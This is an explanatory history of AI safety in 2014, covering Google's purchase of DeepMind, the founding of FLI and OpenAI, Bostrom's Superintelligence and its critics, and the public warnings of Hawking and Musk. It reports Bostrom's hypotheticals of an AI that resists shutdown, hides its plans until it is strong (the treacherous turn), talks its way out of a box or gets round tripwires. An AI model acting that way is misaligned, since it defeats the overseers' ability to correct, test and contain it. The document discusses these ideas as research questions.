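# AI safety in 2014: Superintelligence and the first mainstream warnings

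## The field in early 2014: Google buys DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute is founded

Before 2014, the worry that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves and be unable to control them had occupied a few small institutes. That year it reached newspapers, bestseller lists and the terms of a corporate takeover. In January Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general-purpose machine intelligence. In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that the danger is real. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk all gave public warnings that year, and many AI researchers said they were wrong.

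Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Nobody had built one by 2014. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The idea that AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence is an old one. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same in turn. He called this an intelligence explosion.

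An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not meet this definition if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide tyranny with no way out might. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues goals in keeping with human interests. Few people used the word "alignment" at the start of 2014. Some spoke of "friendly AI", and Bostrom wrote of the "control problem", which is how the makers of a superintelligence could ensure that it does what they intend. Throughout the year's events, the fear was that someone would build a superintelligence before anyone had solved that problem. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous even if it were neither malicious nor conscious.

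### Who worked on the question

Three institutes did most of the work on AI safety. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and its staff of perhaps twenty studied existential risks of every kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley dated from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, helped to set it up as the Singularity Institute. It worked only on AI, with a handful of full-time researchers and roughly a million dollars a year, nearly all of it from private donors. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped to build Skype, had announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, but in January 2014 it had hardly any staff beyond its famous advisers.

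These figures are rough, but with any plausible correction, the people working full-time on how to control a superintelligence would still have fitted into one seminar room. The groups also overlapped a good deal. Tallinn, for example, gave money to MIRI, co-founded CSER and had invested in DeepMind.

### What AI could do: seven Atari games

The best guide to the state of the art in early 2014 is the result that made DeepMind well known. In December 2013, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play seven video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, from the screen image and the score.

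The program was a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its input was the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Its output was one number for each possible move of the joystick: an estimate of how much score the player would collect from then on after making that move. Call this estimate $Q(s,a)$, for situation $s$ and action $a$. If the estimates were perfect they would satisfy the Bellman equation,

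$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of a move equals the points $r$ it earns immediately plus the value of the best move in the next situation $s'$, with later points discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The network began with random estimates. After each move, the training procedure could compare the network's estimate with the right-hand side of the equation and adjust the network to shrink the gap. At first the network moved entirely at random; over the first million frames the share of random moves fell to a tenth. It stored the latest million frames and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are too similar to teach it much. Training ran for ten million frames per game.

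Mnih and colleagues compared average scores with those of earlier learning programs and of a human player:

| Game | Best earlier learning program | DeepMind's network | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

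The main result was that the network beat every previous method on six games and a human expert on three, although an evolutionary method with hand-built object detection had one better run on Space Invaders. "Expert" is a little generous, since the human score is the median after about two hours of play. The network's generality impressed people. The researchers told it nothing about any particular game and used the same design and settings throughout, except for one small adjustment for Space Invaders, where the usual frame-skipping made the lasers invisible.

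The network's lowest scores relative to the human player's were on Seaquest, at 6 per cent, and Q\*bert, at about 10 per cent. Mnih and colleagues put this down to games that need a strategy over long stretches of time, and so require planning. A system that could not do the planning Seaquest required was no threat to anybody. The case for worry in 2014 rested on where the method might lead, not on what such systems could already do.

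The paper notes that the evolutionary method, when trained repeatedly on one deterministic game at a time, found strategies that exploited design flaws in several of the games. This might have interested a reader worried about alignment, because the programmers wanted skilful play but had asked for points.

### The sale

Demis Hassabis, a former games programmer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2011, before Google bought the company in early 2014, Legg told an interviewer that AI was the number one risk of this century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

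Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, recruiting PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek for a joint bid in late 2013, according to the lawsuit covered in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reported that Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page argued at Musk's birthday celebration that year over whether AI could replace humans. Shortly afterwards Musk urged Hassabis not to sell, telling him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," but Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google.

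News that Google was buying DeepMind broke on Sunday 26 January 2014. A Google spokesperson confirmed the acquisition to The Verge but would not comment on the price. The rest of the first day's coverage came from unnamed sources, most of them speaking to The Information, a technology news site whose report The Domains (2014) quoted at length. Several people familiar with the negotiations said that Google was paying more than $500 million and that Facebook had been in serious talks with DeepMind late in 2013, which had ended for unclear reasons. Two people familiar with the deal said that Google had agreed to establish an ethics board to ensure that nobody abused the technology.

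Reports of the price Google paid for DeepMind never agreed. Re/code, which broke the story, reported $400 million. The Guardian later reported £400 million, about $660 million at the exchange rate of the day, so someone may have confused the two currencies. Twelve years later, Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a reprint of an article from The Verge, still gave a range of $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind had about fifty people, and even the lowest figure was hundreds of times what MIRI spent in a year.

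### What became of the ethics board

The board is the most important part of the deal here because it appeared to be the first safety condition written into the purchase of an AI company. The Information's sources had said only that Google "agreed to establish" a board, but The Verge later wrote in an update that Google "has created" one.

It was also unclear what such a board would do. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University quoted in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, thought it should only raise issues that software designers might overlook. DeepMind's founders seem to have wanted a much more powerful board. In 2019 The Economist's sister magazine *1843* described a separate agreement, signed before the sale, that would give an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. Outsiders had no way to tell whether the board could only advise Google or could also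 overrule it.

In January 2017, three years after the sale, *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (Hern, 2017) reported that senior people at DeepMind had confirmed that the board existed and liked to cite it as proof that the company was leading the way on ethics. But DeepMind would not tell The Guardian who sat on the board, what it discussed, or whether it had ever officially met. The newspaper had asked Google and DeepMind repeatedly and had received one answer on the record.

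According to Isaacson's biography of Musk, Page agreed to a safety council that included Musk. The council met once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, with Page, Hassabis and Google's chairman Eric Schmidt present, and Musk came away thinking it was worthless. Musk is not a neutral witness on Google, and this council may not have been the ethics board reported in 2014. But neither Google nor DeepMind has produced a record of a board that met regularly and made decisions, and after this long the simplest explanation is that no such board existed.

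DeepMind tried other arrangements. In October 2017 it opened a research unit. Legassick and Harding (2017) introduced it in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, writing that AI could benefit the world "only if held to the highest ethical standards". Unlike the board, the unit was public, but it published research and had no veto. The founders also privately pressed Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting one.

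According to several later accounts, the sale was also conditional on Google not using DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Google never published such a term. In 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It deleted the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, and another executive signed the post explaining the change, which cited global competition over AI and national security.

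### A rival to DeepMind

The founding of OpenAI was a larger consequence of the sale than the ethics board, and it is unusually easy to trace through the court records of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman. The first message in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is one Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others met for dinner in July. According to the counterclaims filed by OpenAI (2025), they mainly discussed whether a new project could become and stay competitive with DeepMind. They launched OpenAI that December.

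In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk's lawyers describe the lab that Altman proposed as a "meaningful counterweight to Google's DeepMind". OpenAI's lawyers give the same account of the motive, and it is probably right, since the two sides are hostile and agree about very little else.

They differ on whose idea it was. Musk testified in 2026 that Page had been content for AI to wipe out humanity so long as the AI survived, and had called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The remark may have helped to persuade Musk, but his testimony is a litigant's memory of a private argument more than ten years earlier, and Altman makes the proposal in the email of May 2015.

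The emails also suggest what frightened the founders. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016, in a message reprinted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was worried about who would own a superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's control problem is whether anyone, including the owner, could control one. A second laboratory is a sensible remedy if the danger is Page or Hassabis. But if the danger is that nobody knows how to align the machine, a second laboratory adds a competitor and shortens the time available to find out. Hassabis made a related complaint in January 2016, when OpenAI's founders were praising the open release of AI research. He wrote to Musk that this was "actually very dangerous" and no cure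 for "the AI problem", as Digitpatrox recounts.

The fear first directed at Google later extended to Musk. In September 2017 two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that they too worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that for the same reason they would not accept a structure that could make Musk a dictator. Musk left the board in February 2018, and by the end of that year he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant to DeepMind, without dramatic change, at zero. By August 2026, however, when Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk had already lost his lawsuit by then. A jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, as O'Brien (2026) notes in *The OpenAI trial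 offered clues but no verdict*.

### The Future of Life Institute

While Google was absorbing DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in the Boston area, joining three existing institutes. Its five founders were Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a doctoral student in psychology; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; and Tallinn, who was founding his second such institute in two years. Most accounts date the founding to March 2014, but FLI's own history page gives May. Most likely, the founders organised in March and went public in May. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) gives the official launch as 7 p.m. on Saturday 24 May, in an MIT lecture hall.

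The programme that night covered several powerful technologies, of which AI was one. The actor Alan Alda moderated. George Church spoke on synthetic biology, Ting Wu on personal genetics, Andrew McAfee on what automation would do to prosperity and inequality, and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, on near-term AI and autonomous weapons. Only Tallinn spoke on the long-term future of AI. The mission statement reprinted in CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) was just as broad, referring to "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future".

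From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a closed conference in Puerto Rico that brought together academic and industrial AI researchers and people from FHI and MIRI. The conference produced an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The letter avoided predicting doom so that researchers who found Bostrom's scenarios far-fetched could sign it too. On 15 January, Musk gave FLI $10 million to fund such research. In July, FLI announced its first grants, about $7 million for 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications, with some of the money coming from the foundation Open Philanthropy. This was a lot of money for a field in which MIRI ran on a million dollars a year, and much of it went to university computer scientists who had never worked on AI safety before.

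### The year in dates

- **26 January:** Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind.
- **March:** Tegmark and four others found FLI, by most accounts.
- **19 April:** Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish a joint warning in the Huffington Post; a version runs in The Independent on 1 May.
- **24 May:** FLI holds its launch at MIT.
- **July:** Oxford University Press publishes *Superintelligence* in Britain, with the American edition following in September.
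- **Early August:** Musk recommends the book on Twitter and calls AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.
- **24 October:** Musk, speaking at MIT, compares work on AI to summoning a demon.
- **November:** Russell sets out the case for concern on Edge.org, in a debate with sceptics.
- **2 December:** Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race.
- **December:** MIRI releases its technical research agenda.

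## Bostrom's Superintelligence: the argument and its first reviewers

In *Superintelligence*, published in Britain on 3 July 2014, Bostrom starts by comparing people with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger, but their survival now depends on what people do, because people have cleverer brains. If machines became cleverer than people, humanity's survival would likewise depend on what the machines did. According to the summary on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page, humanity has one advantage, which is that "we get to make the first move".

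Few of the ideas in *Superintelligence* were new. I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion half a century earlier, Yudkowsky had been writing about unfriendly AI for over a decade, and Bostrom had already published the two central theses in a journal. But most of this work was scattered across conference papers and blog posts. Bostrom organised it into a step-by-step argument, which made it easier for sceptics to identify the step they thought was wrong.

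### The argument in six steps

1. Several routes lead to superintelligence. Bostrom considers AI software, the emulation of a human brain on a computer, genetic enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks of people and machines. He thinks AI is the likeliest to get there. Its owners could copy it, edit it and give it more memory, none of which anyone can do with a brain. Drawing partly on a survey of experts, he gives human-level AI a fair chance of arriving by mid-century.

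2. Growth may be fast once AI does AI research. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". A slow one would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thinks a slow takeoff is the least likely.

3. The first project may gain a decisive lead. If the takeoff lasts a month and the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader will have a superintelligence before the rival has passed human level. Its system might then be able to get its way across the whole world.

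4. A superintelligence could have almost any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had set out two years before. Intelligence, as he uses the word, is skill at achieving ends, and skill does not settle which ends to pursue. Brundage (2015), in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. It would be an odd person, but there is no contradiction in it.

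5. Agents with very different goals would seek the same means. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. A machine that someone has switched off makes no paperclips and proves no theorems, so whichever of these is its goal, it has a reason to stay on. For similar reasons it would protect its goals from change, make itself more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources.

6. The default outcome may therefore be catastrophic. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence that wants only more paperclips, which Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, retold for American readers. The machine bears nobody any malice. It turns everything within reach into paperclips or paperclip factories, and people are within reach.

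Orthogonality means only that a very intelligent system could have bad goals. To show that bad goals are likely, Bostrom needs the further premise that the goals people actually want a machine to have are complicated and hard to write down, while goals like counting paperclips are easy. He argues for that too, but it is a claim about engineering, and an engineer might find a way around the difficulty.

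Testing might not reveal that a system is unsafe. Suppose a system's goal is to please its sponsor, and it works out that the surest method is to rewire the sponsor's brain. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that if the system is still weak, it "might temporarily conceal its canny new idea" until nobody can resist. He calls this the treacherous turn. A safe system and an unsafe one that understood its position would both behave well while they were weak, so a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence that a system was safe.

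### Why the simple remedies fail

Bostrom's remedies either limit what the system can do or shape what it wants.

Bostrom discusses several ways to limit a superintelligence and regards them all as temporary at best. One is to keep it in a "box", a computer with no connection to the outside world. But somebody has to read its output for it to be useful, and it might talk that person into letting it out. Engineers could keep the system too weak to be dangerous, but then it may not be useful. They could install tripwires that shut it down at signs of trouble, but these would be less reliable against a system that knew about them. Even an "oracle" that only answers questions could mislead the people asking, or give its owner enormous power.

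The remaining option is to shape the system's motivation. Bostrom shows that the obvious method, writing the goal down, can go badly wrong if the system takes it literally. A system told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into grins. Brundage quotes a similar example from Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, who said that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

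Bostrom's preferred approach is to have the system learn what people value, or would value if they knew more and thought more clearly. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* makes a good objection, which is that we would have to take the superintelligent machine's word that it had estimated our wishes correctly. The reviewer suspected that some readers would call this cheating. It would be if Bostrom had offered a finished method, but he offered it as a research problem, which MIRI was also working on. Brundage notes that none of the book's better proposals was detailed enough for anyone to build soon.

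### What the reviewers made of it

The newspapers were kinder than one might expect to a long philosophical book about hypothetical machines. Clive Cookson, the Financial Times's science editor, found the prose opaque in places but agreed that society should start thinking now about how to give machines good values. In the Guardian, Caspar Henderson noted that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense and that similar hopes for the field had been disappointed in the 1960s, but he thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The Economist complained that much of the book was speculation built on plausible conjecture, but still recommended it because the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter so much. Tom Chivers in the Telegraph found the book hard work but worth the effort.

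Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician writing in the magazine Axess, thought the book might prove the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, and admired how often Bostrom qualified his own claims. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, called it by far the best work on the subject to date. He was less impressed by the closing chapters on policy, where Bostrom recommends, for example, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but gives little idea of which ones or how. Brundage also thought the book "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid takeoff.

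The book sold far better than academic philosophy usually does. It ranked seventeenth on the New York Times list of science bestsellers for August 2014, the month Musk recommended it on Twitter. Bill Gates also recommended it, and Sam Altman wrote early in 2015 that it was the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. These endorsements show the book's reach but do little to show that its argument is sound. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom and did not want to criticise him publicly told the Financial Times for a later profile that runaway superintelligence would not rank among the ten worst existential threats.

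The newspaper reviewers mostly asked whether human-level AI was coming at all. They said much less about how fast AI would advance afterwards, though much of the book depends on this. If the takeoff lasts decades, people can watch early systems misbehave and correct them, and a single project won't necessarily gain a decisive lead.

### The growth formula

Bostrom models the takeoff with one equation. If $I$ is the intelligence of a system, then

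$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $O$ is optimization power, the effort people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by their skill. $R$ is recalcitrance, the difficulty of making the system more intelligent by a given amount. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without assumptions about how $O$ and $R$ behave.

The following numbers are illustrative. $I$ starts at 1, and time is in years. In the first row, people supply constant effort. In the other rows, the system does its own research, so effort equals $I$.

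| Effort $O$ | Recalcitrance $R$ | Intelligence after $t$ years | Years until $I = 2$ | Years until $I = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1 + t/10$ | 10 | 30 |
| $I$ | 10 | $e^{t/10}$ | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| $I$ | $10/I$ | $1/(1 - t/10)$ | 5 | 7.5 |
| $I$ | $10I^2$ | $\sqrt{1 + t/5}$ | 15 | 75 |

In the third row, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at year 10. Physical limits would stop any real machine short of that, but before then it would be improving too fast for any government to keep up. In the fourth row, the system works just as hard on itself but makes less progress than the humans in the first row, whose effort is constant, because improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them.

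So self-improvement does not produce an explosion by itself. With effort equal to $I$, growth is exponential if recalcitrance is constant, and slower than exponential if recalcitrance rises as any positive power of $I$. The conclusion depends on recalcitrance, which nobody had measured by 2014.

Bostrom judged recalcitrance only informally. He thought it was high for organisations, since a vast effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He thought it might be low for AI, because one last insight might complete a system whose other parts were ready, a machine that could read might quickly absorb everything people had written, and its owners could buy more hardware.

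A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post in the online reading group she ran for MIRI, challenged this by asking why a human-level machine that reads very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, later trained them on much of the public internet while their abilities were still far below human level, and spent heavily on hardware at the same time. Much of the easy gain that Bostrom had expected after human level therefore came before it.

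### Hanson, Grace and Bengio

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had argued with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion since 2008, replied to the book in July 2014. He accepted that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly everything, but objected to the idea that one small project could get there so far ahead of everyone else. He saw both minds and good software as large collections of specialised parts. Intelligence, in his view, is just the name for being good at many tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it", as Brundage quotes him. To overtake the world, a project would have to improve thousands of parts faster than the rest of the world combined, while everyone else was also using better software to write better software. Hanson compared Bostrom's picture to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith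 building it alone.

This objection applies more to step 3 than to step 2, because the whole world could speed up enormously without any one project getting far ahead of the others. Events so far support Hanson on that point, since several companies build the most capable systems and none has gone from obscurity to dominance within weeks. But AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his later view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long.

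Grace disputed the preceding step. She rewrote Bostrom's chapter as a chain of ten claims, filled in the assumptions it seemed to need, and concluded, "I personally don't think it holds". Her main doubt concerned the crossover, Bostrom's term for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. She asked what it would take for a project to produce most of its own inputs. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its working time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Many firms have feedback of this kind, and nobody notices it. Bostrom needed a reason to think that AI projects would soon be very different.

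She also checked whether more effort reliably produces faster progress, as the formula requires if recalcitrance stays constant. She looked at renewable energy, where public funding had jumped around the start of the 1980s, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and the measures of progress. As she says, this was a brief look at some graphs for a single technology, but Bostrom had no comparable data to support his view.

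Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, doubted that intelligence could rise so far. In January 2015 he told Popular Science that AI research might one day face "a kind of wall", because the difficulty of some problems grows exponentially with their size. He suggested that human intelligence may have met the same wall, which might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than people. Computers might then become only as smart as people, with quicker access to knowledge. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would climb steeply somewhere near human level. Bengio presented this as a guess and said that nobody could do better than guess.

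Bengio has since changed his mind about the danger. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also argued in an essay that a computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass people, because computers have technical advantages. Bostrom had made much the same point in 2014. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer designs for AI. He now thinks that a machine could become dangerous without breaking through the wall, which could still exist.

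### AI research done by AI: the evidence of 2026

In November 2026 the outside evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the closest thing yet to a measurement of Bostrom's feedback loop. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

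Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, seemingly driven by one such cause, the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

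If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, AI accounts for roughly 40 per cent of Anthropic's current progress. That is far more than Grace's 0.05 per cent, but Bostrom's definition of the crossover requires half, so on these figures Anthropic has not reached it.

The same figures also bear on recalcitrance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Because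 the easy ideas are found first, Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Getting twice the progress from ten times the labour shows diminishing returns, as Bostrom's critics expected, and is nothing like the third row of the table. But AI labour can grow much faster than a human workforce, which may more than offset the diminishing returns for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described. One year of benchmark scores cannot show how long the acceleration will last, and the scores may not carry over to messier work.

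Anthropic has better evidence, but METR says the company redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This also bears on Hanson's objection, because he expected innovators to sell their improvements, so that everybody would advance together. Anthropic sells access to its models, but it also uses stronger, unreleased ones and keeps some of its methods to itself. It is still unclear how large a lead that could give one company.

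The finding also had a consequence under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

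### Bostrom since

Bostrom now worries more about the harm from waiting. In 2025 he proposed that AGI be developed under government rules by companies whose shares people all over the world could buy, the sort of concrete suggestion that Brundage had found lacking in the book. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The disease stands for ordinary mortality, about 170,000 deaths a day.

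His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

$$(1 - x) \cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97 per cent. Once he allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, some delay is often worthwhile, typically a few years at most. For many settings of the model he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment: "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

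The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on whom one counts. The model includes only people alive today, whereas in *Superintelligence* the chief reason to fear extinction was the loss of all future generations. In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse that side too but left it out for length. The brief pause also requires that someone be able to stop between AGI and superintelligence, which would be very hard in a takeoff lasting minutes or days. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no single moment of launch, only a continuous and distributed series of advances, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to the book's.

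In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström (2026), who had compared the book to *Silent Spring*, reads the new paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

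## The public warnings of Hawking, Russell and Musk, and the sceptics' replies

Far more people saw a headline about Stephen Hawking in 2014 than read Bostrom's book. The first of those headlines came more than two months before the book, when the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, on 19 April. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, was the only one of the four who worked in AI. The occasion was the opening weekend of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film in which Johnny Depp plays a researcher who becomes an enormously powerful machine intelligence. The four scientists wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction was tempting but could be "our worst mistake ever".

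Hawking, Russell and their co-authors grouped the risks by how soon they might arise. In the near term, armies were considering weapons that pick their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation. In the longer term, they wrote, no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, and a machine that surpassed people might go on improving itself as Good had described. They imagined it outsmarting financial markets and manipulating political leaders. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

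The article's physical argument is sound, but it shows only that such machines are possible. The article does not explain why a superintelligence would harm anyone. Bostrom takes several chapters to explain this, which is too long for a newspaper column, but readers who had just seen the trailer for *Transcendence* could easily imagine a reason themselves.

The authors also complained that hardly anyone was preparing. They argued that if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not reply "call us when you get here", yet this was more or less what was happening with AI. They wrote that little serious research existed outside four non-profit institutes: CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. That was true, but the authors were not impartial. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned in its notice of the article,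 and Tegmark was about to launch FLI. The author notes in the British version listed only their university posts, prizes and books.

That version ran in The Independent on 1 May, with a photograph of Hawking and a headline that began with his name. The line below called the other three "a group of leading scientists". By 5 May a blog had run the story as *Stephen Hawking Warns Of Possible Dire Threat To Mankind* (2014). Its subtitle had Hawking calling AI itself possibly humanity's worst mistake, though the article had said this of complacency about AI. Some editors were more careful, and the trade magazine Electronic Design kept "and coauthors" in its headline. But MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* was probably right that most people came away with "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!" and none of the reasoning. The names left out included Russell's, the one that would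 have carried weight with AI researchers.

### Musk, from June to October

Musk's first widely reported remarks came in a CNBC interview on 17 June. He said he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, a San Francisco AI company, to keep an eye on the technology, and did not much care about the return. *Elon Musk: I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe* (Weiss, 2014) reports that he added that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. Musk brought up the *Terminator* films himself and said, in words that Fortune later reprinted, "There are some scary outcomes." The investor Roger McNamee told CNBC that people would probably pollute the earth beyond repair before anyone got this kind of AI to work.

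On the first weekend of August, Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter after reading it. He warned that "we need to be super careful" with AI, as Newcomb (2014) reported in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*.

Musk's best statement of the argument received less attention than either. Geier (2014) reported in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* that in early October he described a machine that improves itself and whose "utility function", the quantity it tries to maximise, happens to be bad for people. His example was an anti-spam program that works out that the surest way to get rid of spam is to get rid of human beings. As in Bostrom's paperclip story, the machine does harm by pursuing its goal, without any malice.

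Two weeks later, on 24 October, Musk was at the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department to talk about rockets. Asked about AI, he guessed that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, and compared its makers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He also said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". CSER, whose advisory board he had joined some months earlier, printed the answer in full. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he thought HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* covers his plans for Mars but omits the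 demon remark.

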